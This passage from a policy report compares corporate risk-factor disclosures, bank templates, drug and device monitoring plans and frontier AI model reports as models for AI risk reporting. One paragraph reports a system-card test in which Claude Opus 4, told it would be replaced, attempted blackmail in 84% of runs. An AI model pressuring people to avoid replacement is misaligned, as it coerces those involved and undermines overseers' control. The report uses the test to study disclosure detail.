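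## Risk reporting by listed companies and banks

Financial regulators have tried several formats between the fixed tables of a trial registry and free text. Companies listed in the United States must describe their risks, but they choose the wording. They must also label the figures in their accounts with machine-readable tags, most from a standard list and some they create themselves. Large banks report many of their risks in tables designed by an international committee. Far more of these documents exist than AI model reports, and researchers can see what happened to the companies afterwards.

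### Risk factors in free prose

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began requiring companies to include a section on risk factors, called Item 1A, in their annual reports. Previously, companies needed such a section only when they offered securities to the public. The rule specifies the section's topic but little else, and a company does not have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost.

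Critics expected companies to list every possible risk in mandatory disclosures. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Remington Arms, a gun maker that in 2009 warned investors about economic downturns, weather and acts of God, as almost any manufacturer could have done.

Campbell and colleagues analysed 9,076 annual reports for 2005 to 2008 to find out how typical this was. The average risk section had 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. They used software to count how often more than 300 keywords appeared in each section and to sort them into financial, legal and tax risks, other economy-wide risks, and other company-specific risks. They then compared the counts with signs of risk visible before the report came out, such as the company's debts and the volatility of its share price.

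Riskier companies used more risk keywords. A company whose share price was one standard deviation more volatile used about 12% more, other things being equal. The mix of topics also fitted the company. If its debts were higher by 10% of its assets, the share of keywords about financial risk was about 1.5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 13%. The sections were therefore not pure boilerplate, but this is an easy test to pass. Investors could already see the debts in the accounts, and a keyword count can't show whether a company described the right danger.

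Campbell and colleagues therefore also looked for new information. They predicted the content of each section from the previous year's section and the company's characteristics, which accounted for about 80% of the variation. When a company wrote more about risk than predicted, its shares tended to do worse around the filing date and to be more volatile over the following year. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that shares of companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports also did worse around the filing date than shares of companies that did not.

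### Measuring specificity and boilerplate

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk-factor sections were in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*. Their software counted the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. A company that says it depends on Microsoft in China scores higher than one that says it depends on "a supplier" in "one region". The average section had about five such terms per 100 words, fewer than in the rest of the annual report. The scores had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings by accounting students, so the measure is useful but rough.

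The software would give a very high score to a list of office addresses, but would probably give zero to the sentence "The filter misses about a third of requests written in Tagalog", which contains no name, date or percentage of the kind it looks for.

Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more, in either direction, when the risk section was more specific. The effect was small, with a one-standard-deviation increase in specificity adding 0.08 percentage points to an average price movement of 4% over the three days around filing. Sums of money and dates contributed most.

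The researchers tested whether companies that write specifically simply have shares that react strongly to any annual report. They compared each company's 2006 score with its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no relationship, which makes that explanation less likely.

They also studied whether specific disclosures helped professional readers. Since 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give optimistic, central and pessimistic valuations of each company. If analysts understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should signal that the central one could be badly wrong. It did for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk sections, but for the least specific fifth the gap had no clear relationship with the later error. The sample was only 627 observations from one bank,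 and companies that write clearly may be easier to analyse for other reasons. Still, this is among the better evidence that specificity helps people use a document and does not just make it look informative.

Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specifically about their risks, probably because they feared helping competitors. The link between specificity and price movements appeared only among companies that spent nothing on it. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they have the same reason to stay vague when a rule lets them decide how much detail to give.

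*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) covers 75,991 annual reports (which the SEC calls 10-Ks) from 1996 to 2013. Dyer and colleagues counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across companies that year, and as sticky if it repeated an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. In the median report, 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences and 67% were in sticky ones.

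The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 over the period. Reports also became less specific, more repetitive and harder to read. Changes in companies' size, complexity and profits did not explain the trend. Dyer and colleagues used software that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. Of 150 topics, three accounted for virtually all the growth: fair values (estimates of what assets are currently worth), internal controls and risk factors. New requirements covered all three. Companies often wrote at length even when a requirement was less relevant to them, and their text was particularly full of boilerplate.

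The added text may still have been useful. A company is right to repeat a warning if the risk hasn't changed, and Dyer and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found the reports helpful. In *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, Miller (2017) also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can misjudge |
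|---|---|---|
| Risk keywords (Campbell and colleagues) | Words associated with risk, by type | A long list of remote dangers looks informative |
| Specificity (Hope and colleagues) | Names, dates, sums and percentages per word | A precise description without names or figures scores badly |
| Boilerplate (Dyer and colleagues) | Words in sentences with phrases common to many companies | A standard phrase may describe a serious risk that many companies share |
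| Stickiness (Dyer and colleagues) | Words in sentences with phrases from last year's report | An old warning may still be accurate |

The findings are compatible, because Campbell and colleagues compared companies with one another, while Dyer and colleagues mainly followed the whole market over time. A risk section can consist largely of stock phrases and still contain a few sentences that tell investors something new, though readers have to find them. Many companies that were free to choose their own wording copied each other or their own earlier reports, whereas supporters of free formats hope that an AI developer without a template will think about its own system.

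Companies had a legal reason to list many risks. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the compulsory risk factor section may count as the "meaningful cautionary language" that protects companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A lawyer who wants this protection will add risks and seldom delete any. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies very rarely removed a risk once they had included it.

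Companies can also be sued for vague disclosures. Investors who sued Credit Suisse over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticised the bank's disclosures, including its risk section. Credit Suisse settled for $70 million in 2011. In 2015, according to Hope and colleagues, investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its discussion of competition had not named its rival Overstock. The safest response to both kinds of lawsuit is a long list that includes some specific items, and many risk sections take this form.

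### The SEC's changes in 2020

By 2020 the SEC had been asking companies for years to avoid disclosing generic risks, but it acknowledged that such disclosures were still common (quoted in Shearman & Sterling, *SEC Approves Final Amendments Modernizing Disclosure Requirements of Regulation S-K*, 2020). In August that year it changed the rules for how companies describe their risks, legal proceedings and business. These rules had not been significantly revised in more than 30 years (SEC, 2020).

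Companies must now group their risks under headings. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Modernizes Business, Legal Proceedings, Risk Factor Disclosures* explains that risks that could apply generally to other companies must go at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". According to Maslon's *SEC Amends Disclosure Requirements for Business and Risk Descriptions*, if the risk section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of up to two pages near the front of the document.

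The SEC thus standardised the order of the section but not its content. Readers can skip the generic part, and the company must decide which of its warnings are generic. But a company can avoid the generic label by adding its own name or a product to a standard warning, and there is no limit on length.

The SEC also changed the wording from "most significant" risks to "material" risks, which National Law Review explains as those a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding how to invest or vote. The change was meant to sharpen the focus of disclosures but may do the opposite, because a large company may have dozens of material risks, while "most significant" suggests a short list.

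In the same package, the SEC required companies to describe their workforce, which it calls human capital, but did not prescribe measures such as staff turnover or injury rates. According to White & Case's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Disclosures and Adds Human Capital Resources*, companies have to cover the subject only to the extent that it is material to the business as a whole. The commissioners approved the package by three votes to two, and Maslon reports that the dissenters objected to this "generic and vague" approach.

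Early evidence supported the dissenters. In *Human Capital Disclosure*, Batish, Gordon and colleagues (2021) examined early reports under the rule and found that some companies explained their approach well, but most of the text was boilerplate and companies seldom gave figures. Two employers with very different staff turnover could both write that they valued their people, whereas a requirement to report turnover under a common definition would have shown the difference.

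### Standard and custom tags

Companies combine standard and company-specific items more systematically in their financial statements. Since 2009, the SEC has required companies, starting with the largest, to tag figures in a computer language called XBRL. Each tag identifies a number as, for example, the company's revenue in a certain year, in dollars. This lets anyone collect the same item from thousands of companies without reading their accounts.

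Companies take most tags from a standard list with thousands of entries, and may create their own, called extensions, when no entry fits. Without extensions, an airline might have to report an unusual fuel contract under a label that means something else, and software would treat different things as equal. But if companies created too many extensions, their reports would have few items in common to compare. An AI regulator that wanted developers to report test results in a common database would also have to decide how freely to allow extensions.

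Companies did not use this freedom very carefully at first. In *Flex or Break?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2011) examined the largest companies' early filings and judged that 40% of the custom tags were unnecessary because the standard list already contained an equivalent. These tags made the companies' accounts harder to compare without giving readers any more information.

Standard tags may also limit how much managers adjust reported profits. Managers must estimate many figures, such as how much customers will fail to pay, and can use these estimates to make profits look better or smoother. Kim, Kim and Lim (2019), in *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?*, found fewer signs of such adjustments after companies began tagging, and linked the decline to standard tags rather than custom ones. This is possibly because outsiders can spot an odd figure more easily when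 they can compare it with other companies' figures. The link could also arise because companies with simple businesses need fewer custom tags and may have less room to adjust their profits.

The same problem affects the total number of tags. Hoitash and Hoitash (2018), in *Measuring Accounting Reporting Complexity with XBRL*, found that companies with more distinct tagged items were more likely to misstate their accounts and took longer to audit. Complicated companies have more items to tag and more opportunities to make mistakes, so the tags probably did not cause the errors. A regulator could still use an unusual number of custom fields as a reason to look more closely.

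Machine-readable formats can also change what companies choose to publish. Dyer and colleagues cite research by Elizabeth Blankespoor, who found that companies disclosed more figures after XBRL arrived. Companies may see more point in providing numbers when readers can process them easily. But XBRL tags do not cover the prose in Item 1A, so they have done little to make companies' descriptions of risk comparable.

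European rules make custom tags easier to interpret. A company that creates one for a figure in its main financial statements generally has to link it to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning. An airline, for example, could give a fuel contract an exact label, and software could still place it in a broader category of financial contracts. This preserves more detail than a field marked "other" and makes figures easier to compare than an unlinked custom tag would.

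### Templates for banks

International rules for banks have moved further towards fixed formats. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, divides its rules into three pillars: minimum capital, review by supervisors and public disclosure. Under the third pillar, banks publish information about their risks so that investors can avoid a risky bank or demand better terms from it.

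The Basel Committee tightened its Pillar 3 disclosure rules after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015), it concluded that the earlier rules had not helped people identify banks' material risks early, and that banks' reports were not comparable enough for readers to judge whether a bank had sufficient capital.

Part of the difficulty was that many large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. Suppose two banks each have €100 billion of loans and must hold capital worth 8% of those loans after weighting them for risk. If the first bank's model gives an average weight of 30% and the second's gives 50%, they need €2.4 billion and €4 billion of capital respectively. A reader who sees only these totals can't tell whether the first bank has safer loans or a more optimistic model.

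The Committee responded with a set of templates that allow two levels of flexibility. It fixed the format for figures it considered essential to analysing a bank's capital requirements. One fixed table, for example, divides loans by estimated probability of default and shows the average risk weight in each band. This lets readers see whether two banks assign different weights to loans they consider equally likely to default. Banks may add rows, or delete those that are irrelevant or not meaningful, but they may not renumber the rest.

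The Committee allowed flexible formats for information that was useful but less central to the capital calculation. A bank can use the suggested table or its own, as long as the level of detail is similar. It also describes its approach to managing risk in free text and is expected to explain significant changes in the fixed tables. The Committee wanted readers to be able to compare figures, and managers to be able to comment on their own bank's risks.

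One of the flexible tables compares the default rates a bank predicted with those that occurred. This is arguably the best evidence of whether the bank understands its risks, so there is a case for fixing its format as well. The Committee's division between fixed and flexible formats reflects the purpose of calculating capital, and might have been different if the main aim had been to expose poor judgement. The drafters of an AI template would similarly have to decide whether a comparison of predicted and actual failures belongs in a compulsory field.

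The effect of the 2015 templates is hard to isolate, because large banks adopted them at about the same time and new accounting rules for loan losses followed in 2018. The earlier introduction of the first version of Pillar 3 in Europe offers a better comparison, because banks already had to publish much of the same information under an accounting standard, IFRS 7. Securities regulators generally enforced IFRS 7, while banking supervisors enforced Pillar 3. Bischof, Daske and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Supervisors*, found that banks substantially increased their risk disclosures when Pillar 3 took effect, including disclosures that IFRS 7 already required.

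So a similar requirement produced more information under a different authority. Banking supervisors can examine a bank's records and intervene in its business, which gives the bank a strong reason to take their rules seriously. Accountability to an editor probably helped the expert's requests at BMJ Open in the same way.

### AI in companies' risk sections

AI has recently become a common subject in Item 1A. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Of 385 keyword matches checked, only two were not about AI.

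The disclosures were brief, though, averaging 2.7 different sentences on AI risk per company in 2024. About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the business description, so roughly three-fifths of those naming an AI risk did not describe AI as part of their business. Some may face a real threat from competitors or fraudsters who use AI, while others may have added a paragraph because other companies had done so.

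The researchers read 495 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest listed American technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time and only as a risk. They discarded 51 sentences that were headings or too vague to describe a risk. The companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks and less about harm to people outside the company, although they increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technology's limitations. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. The number of companies that name AI has increased greatly, but it is much less certain that readers can learn more from what they write.

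Cybersecurity reporting took a similar course. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite studies showing that companies wrote more after the SEC issued guidance, though researchers disagreed about whether the quality improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted more standardised requirements, including questions about how companies govern and manage the risk. Regulators may eventually standardise AI risk reporting too if companies continue to write general warnings in free prose.

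*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public to risk factors. That is more than six times the length above which the SEC requires a summary of the risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

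Besides familiar commercial risks, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that increasingly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". These are serious admissions from a company trying to sell its shares. But the second warning would fit any developer of AI agents, and an investor cannot learn from it which model might do this, under what conditions or how often.

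Anthropic's model reports treat the same risk differently. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model learned from emails that the firm planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement had the same values. A reader can repeat this experiment on a later model or ask what Anthropic changed.

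The test was artificial, so 84% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The system card also covers a model that was well over a year old when the company filed to sell shares. Still, the contrast shows how a document's purpose affects its detail. Investors need to know what could reduce the value of their shares, including an incident caused by another developer's AI, which Anthropic also raised as a possibility. A broad warning may be enough for them, and it gives the company legal protection. Safety researchers need the conditions and result of the test. The company largely decides the format of both documents, and the system card shows that free prose can be specific when its readers expect evidence.

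### What share prices can show

Studies of Item 1A rely heavily on share prices because researchers rarely have an independent list of a company's true risks. If the price moves when the report appears, investors have probably learned something. But annual reports contain much besides risk factors, and even a careful study can't remove every other influence on the price. Investors can also overreact to a remote danger, or respond to the prospect of lawsuits rather than the harm itself.

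Different measures can seem to disagree. Campbell and colleagues found that unexpectedly long risk sections preceded more volatile share prices. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that larger changes in individual risk factors were associated with a lower premium for protection against uncertain volatility. These results are compatible, because a new warning can convince investors that a company is riskier while making them more certain about how risky it is. Neither result shows whether the company identified the right risk.

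Share prices are an especially poor measure of harm to people other than shareholders. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer worth $500 billion discloses a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $500 million. If the developer would have to pay only a tenth of any damage, the expected cost to shareholders is $50 million, or 0.01% of the company's value. Nobody could detect a change that small among the ordinary price movements around an annual report, which averaged 4% in the study by Hope and colleagues. A small price reaction would therefore be no reason to dismiss the flaw.

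Investors can also miss information that does affect them. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the wording of companies' quarterly and annual reports with that of their earlier ones. It found no price reaction when the reports came out. But over the following months, an investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than common market risks could explain. Changes in the annual reports also predicted lower profits, later news and bankruptcies.

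This is better evidence that disclosed risks were real, because it compares the documents with later events as well as with investors' first response. One of the paper's examples is Baxter, which made infusion pumps for hospitals. In its annual report filed in February 2010, Baxter added that the outcome of its discussions with the FDA about the pumps was uncertain. In May the FDA announced that it had ordered Baxter to recall the pumps, about 200,000 in all.

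Baxter's warning was a small addition to a long report, and readers could easily have taken it for routine caution unless they compared the report with the previous year's and saw that the warning was new. Regulators could make such comparisons much easier by requiring companies to mark what they have added, removed or reworded since the last report. This would work with either a template or free prose, and it would make it harder for companies to hide a new danger among old ones.

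## Monitoring plans for medicines and medical devices

The EU's risk management plans for medicines are the closest long-running equivalent of the monitoring plans that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. They have been part of drug approval since 2005, and researchers have followed some of them for years to see what became of the risks and studies they listed. A company that sells a medicine has to record changes such as a new warning in an annex to the plan, whereas investors had to compare two of Baxter's annual reports to see that the warning about its pumps was new.

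Medicines need monitoring plans because the trials before approval are too small to show every harm. Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014*, examined the main trials behind European approvals. Among drugs that needed more research after approval, a median of 254 patients per trial received the new drug. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^254) of appearing at least once among 254 patients.

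### The parts of a risk management plan

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets the headings for a medicine's monitoring plan. Under its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), the plan describes the medicine's main risks, the work planned to learn more about them, and the measures intended to reduce harm.

The risks go under three headings. An important identified risk is a harm that sufficient evidence shows the medicine causes, and that could change the balance between its benefits and risks. An important potential risk is a harm that scientists have reason to suspect, for example because similar medicines cause it, but can't yet attribute to this medicine. Missing information is a gap in knowledge about certain patients or uses, such as pregnancy or treatment over many years.

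The table shows how a company might fill in these headings for an invented arthritis drug.

| Heading | Entry | Study meant to settle it | Measure to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important identified risk | Serious infections, which occurred in the trials | Follow patients to learn how often infections occur and who is most at risk | Test for hidden infections before treatment |
| Important potential risk | Cancer, which a similar drug may cause | Compare cancer rates with those of patients on other treatments | Advise caution for patients who have had cancer |
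| Missing information | Effects in pregnancy, because the trials excluded pregnant women | Keep a register of pregnancies and their outcomes | Advise contraception during treatment |

The company updates the plan's entries when results arrive. If the study confirms that the drug causes cancer, the company reclassifies cancer as an identified risk, and if the study finds no link, the company can remove the entry.

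Every medicine's monitoring plan has the same headings, but the entries under them are specific to that medicine. The most unusual heading is the one for missing information, where the company must write down what it does not know. By contrast, the adverse-event tables in trial registries have no place for harms that nobody has looked for. Under a similar heading, an AI developer might have to admit that it never tested its system with children.

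A heading for important missing information does not ensure that a plan lists any, though. Kameyama, Ide and Maeda (2026), in *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans*, found at least one item in only 101 of 330 plans, and almost half of the 101 had just one. This is partly because Japan has traditionally limited the heading to information about patients within the medicine's approved use.

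### Why the EU shortened the lists

Early European plans had the opposite problem. Companies tended to list every group of patients that their trials had excluded, because there were no data on them. *Risk Management Plans* (Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues, 2022), written by employees of the drug company Janssen, describes the old plan as a "safety haven", an all-inclusive list on which nobody could act. Items were easier to add than to remove, as with the risk factors of American companies. *EMA releases the revised Good Pharmacovigilance Practices Module V* (von Bruchhausen, 2017) reports that drug companies had also told regulators that it was hard to decide which risks to include.

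EMA's 2017 revision kept the headings but narrowed what belongs under them. A risk now normally belongs in the plan only if it needs further study or specific action by doctors. A gap in the data counts as missing information only if there is a scientific reason to expect the drug to affect some patients within its approved use differently. For example, a lack of data on patients with kidney disease counts if the body clears the drug through the kidneys.

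The revision also set conditions for removing entries. An identified risk can be removed once researchers understand it well and the precautions have become ordinary medical practice. A potential risk can be removed if the evidence does not support it, or if no study could reasonably be expected to reveal more.

Janssen turned these conditions into three flowcharts and applied them to the plans for 22 products. The median number of entries fell from 18.5 to 3.5, and regulators accepted most of the changes.

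Whether that is an improvement depends on the plan's purpose. Janssen removed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, from one plan because it occurred too rarely for more monitoring to help. This makes sense if the plan is a list of work to do, but it would mislead a reader who takes the plan for a full account of the medicine's risks. In the EU, separate product information for doctors and patients can still list known side effects after they are removed from the plan. An AI developer that shortened its monitoring plan in this way would also need somewhere else to describe the risks it left out.

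Another drawback of tying each entry to a task is that a company can avoid the task by arguing for the entry's removal. Regulators have to agree, which limits the danger. But Esslinger and colleagues counted entries and did not examine whether any of the removed risks later harmed patients. According to its *PRAC workplan 2026*, EMA is due to revise the guidance again.

### What became of the listed risks

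*Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (Vermeer et al., 2014) followed the European plans for 48 drugs. Five years after approval, companies had resolved 20.7% of the original uncertainties but had added new ones at a similar rate, so the total hardly changed. At this pace, half of the original uncertainties would remain about 15 years after approval.

Progress was even slower in Japan. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) compared the first plans for 38 drugs with those in force eight years later.

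| Heading | At approval | Still under the same heading | Moved to identified risks | Removed | Newly added | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risks | 155 | 155 | – | 0 | 29, plus 14 former potential risks | 198 |
| Potential risks | 119 | 105 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 125 |
| Missing information | 59 | 52 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 55 |

These figures offer a rare measure of how well companies anticipate harm in their plans. The companies added 43 identified risks over the eight years, and only 14 of them had been potential risks in the first plan. The other 29, about two-thirds, had not been listed as potential risks. Some of these may have affected patients mentioned in the plan under missing information, but the totals don't show whether they did. Fifteen of the drugs also gained further approvals, mostly for new diseases, so doctors gave them to patients not covered in the first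 plan. Even so, monitoring only the listed risks would have missed most of these harms. The companies found 22 of the 29 unlisted risks through monitoring, which includes general methods such as collecting doctors' reports of side effects, and the other seven through studies for further approvals.

No potential risk was removed from the plans as a false alarm, though probably not all of the remaining 105 were still open questions. Japan's guidance explains when to add a risk but not when to remove one, so companies may have kept risks that their evidence no longer supported. Or the studies may have been unable to establish whether the risks were real. Ishiguro and colleagues note that about 80% of the additional monitoring activities in Japan are studies without a control group. Such a study can count heart attacks among people who take a drug, but can't show how many would have happened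 without it.

### Whether companies finished the planned studies

Regulators sometimes decide that a warning in the package leaflet is not enough and require extra measures, usually educational material for doctors or patients. *Duration of Effectiveness Evaluation of Additional Risk Minimisation Measures* (Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues, 2023) identified 134 medicines that the EU approved with such measures between 2012 and 2021. For 63 of them, the plan included a study of whether the measures worked. The chance of completing this evaluation within five years was 20.7% (confidence interval 7% to 33%). EMA's guidance recommends considering the results when an approval comes up for renewal after five years, but they were usually not available by then.

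Cherla and colleagues followed 200 requirements for further data on 45 cancer drugs. After at least five years, companies had completed 60%, 10% were still within their time limit, and 30% were delayed. The true completion rate may be lower, because the researchers counted a requirement as complete if it had disappeared from the plan, and companies could have removed some entries under the 2017 revision without finishing the work.

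The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* explains that the agency separates studies that US law requires from those that a company agrees to in writing. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70% of open required studies were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. This figure overstates progress, because a study with a distant deadline can be on schedule for years without producing a result. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in 2018, companies had completed 35%, and 24% were delayed.

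Companies had completed 69% of the studies they agreed to in the same year. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a systematic review, also found higher completion rates for agreed studies. Companies may mainly agree to studies that are easy to carry out, so the higher rates don't show that voluntary duties work better. The delays matter because the review found that over half of the studies led to regulatory action or gave doctors new information.

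Earlier American figures look a little better. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports an analysis in which 54% of studies from 2009 and 2010 were complete after five to six years. FDA officials objected that the analysis combined studies the agency had required with those companies had agreed to do, and ignored justifiable delays. Extensions also make completion rates harder to interpret. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* covers 222 studies in children that were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 55% of them, but only 24% by the original date, and half of the studies had received at least one extension.

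| Source | Studies or requirements | Time since approval or requirement | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essink and colleagues | EU evaluations of extra safety measures | 5 years | 21% (estimate) |
| Cherla and colleagues | EU requirements for cancer drugs | At least 5 years | 60% |
| Eglovitch | US required studies from 2018 | About 6 years | 35% |
| RAPS | US required and agreed studies from 2009 and 2010 | 5 to 6 years | 54% |
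| *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* | US required studies in children | 9 years (median) | 55% |

The table can't show which regulator is more effective, because the studies differ in difficulty and the researchers counted them differently. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* makes a closer comparison of cancer drugs in the two systems. After a median of about seven years, companies had met all their clinical obligations for half of the European approvals and for 13 of 17 American ones. But the American figures count an obligation as met if the FDA released the company from it.

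### Poor forms and unfinished work

A better template could correct some of these problems. Public documents gave the planned number of patients for only seven of the 75 new clinical studies that Cherla and colleagues examined, and the duration for only five. Without these facts, an outsider can't judge whether a study is large enough to answer its question. Two compulsory fields in the template would supply them. A rule for removing entries would also help readers of Japanese plans tell current suspicions from old ones.

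Some plans also list a gap without explaining how the company will fill it. Kameyama and colleagues found no additional monitoring activity for 61 of 199 items of missing information, including eight of the 12 concerning older patients. Companies may expect enough older patients to appear in routine reports, but a template could require them to state this and set a date for checking it.

However, a template cannot make a company finish a study. Of the 45 cancer drugs with requirements, 30 had at least one that was ongoing or delayed, and 24 of those 30 still received permanent authorisation. EMA can inspect a company or suspend its approval, and Cherla and colleagues want it to enforce deadlines more firmly. The format was useful because researchers could count the unfinished studies only if the plans and other public documents listed them, but enforcement was weak, and companies that missed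 a deadline seldom lost their approval.

Companies send EMA periodic safety reports, which regulators evaluate in a standard template. From February 2027, companies in a voluntary one-year pilot will draft parts of that evaluation themselves, including the assessment of risks, according to a notice on EMA's *eSubmission portal*. This could save regulators time, but it carries the same danger as pre-filling an audit file with last year's ratings.

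### Surveillance of medical devices

The EU's medical-device regulation, as adopted in 2017, also combines fixed topics with product-specific answers. A manufacturer's surveillance plan must include suitable indicators and threshold values, but the manufacturer chooses them. The manufacturer must also update a periodic safety report at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk devices. The report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device. Readers need these figures to interpret the number of complaints, because 50 complaints from 1,000 users are far more worrying than 50 from a million.

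Device law also covers slow deterioration. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and their monitoring plans must describe how they will detect such an increase. The AI Act's incident rules have no equivalent requirement.

Most AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have no surveillance plan, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. A better template would not help unless a regulator also required a plan.

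### Products that change every few months

A medicine usually keeps the same active ingredient, so a five-year study still describes the product on sale, whereas an AI developer may replace its model within months. EMA's guidance suggests first checking extra safety measures 12 to 18 months after they start, by which time an AI model may be out of use. At the pace Vermeer and colleagues found, a plan would resolve less than 5% of its uncertainties in a year.

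AI developers should be able to work much faster, because they don't have to recruit patients and wait for them to fall ill. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong in a certain way, the problem will occur about 100 times on the first day, though the developer still needs a way to recognise it. The developer can also assign users at random to the old or the new version, which provides the control group that most of the Japanese studies lacked. Some harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, will still appear slowly, and the developer will have to study them across several versions.

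The events that prompt an update to a medicine's plan are useful triggers for updating AI plans too. They include an application for a new use, important new safety data and, for biotechnological medicines, a new manufacturing process. Changing the manufacturing process is similar to retraining a model and selling it under the same name, since the product may have changed in ways that its label does not show.

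Data from Japanese plans suggest that new uses deserve particular attention. Over eight years, plans for drugs with further approvals gained an average of 2.73 entries, compared with 0.48 for the others. Companies also had more occasions to revise the plans for drugs with further approvals, so the new uses may not explain the whole difference. For an AI system, the equivalent events would include a new group of users or access to new tools.

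An AI plan would also need a field for the version of the system that each piece of evidence concerns, which is less important for medicines. Otherwise a developer could close a question about its current model with a study of the previous one.

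## What frontier AI companies' documents include and omit

The EU's duty to write monitoring plans for AI does not begin until December 2027, so researchers can't yet follow such plans for years, as they have with medicines. But they can check how many questions from a common list are answered in the documents AI developers already publish. These audits mainly measure completeness. They show what developers leave out when they are largely free to choose, but not what the same developers would have written in a different format.

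### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

The most detailed audit of model reports uses STREAM, the checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society, and added a three-page template for developers. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model, but not experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

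Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three appeared in spring 2025, before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to suit it. They were also among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report, or too little about the tests STREAM covers to allow a comparison.

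Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, so no more than 23 apply to a single test. The table shows how many criteria each report met at least partly.

| Report and test | Criteria met | Criteria that apply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 | 36% |
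| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Best practice from all three reports | 16 | 23 | 70% |

The gap between the last row and the others is a good argument for a shared list. At least one competitor had already published each of those 16 kinds of detail, so danger or secrecy can't usually explain why the others left it out. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. These omissions look like oversights, which templates are good at correcting.

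Developers are less likely to have simply overlooked the seven criteria that no report met. These include giving an example question, fully describing how testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. An example question might help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models, and testing methods can be commercially valuable. STREAM therefore accepts redacted examples, or a statement from an independent party that has seen the details.

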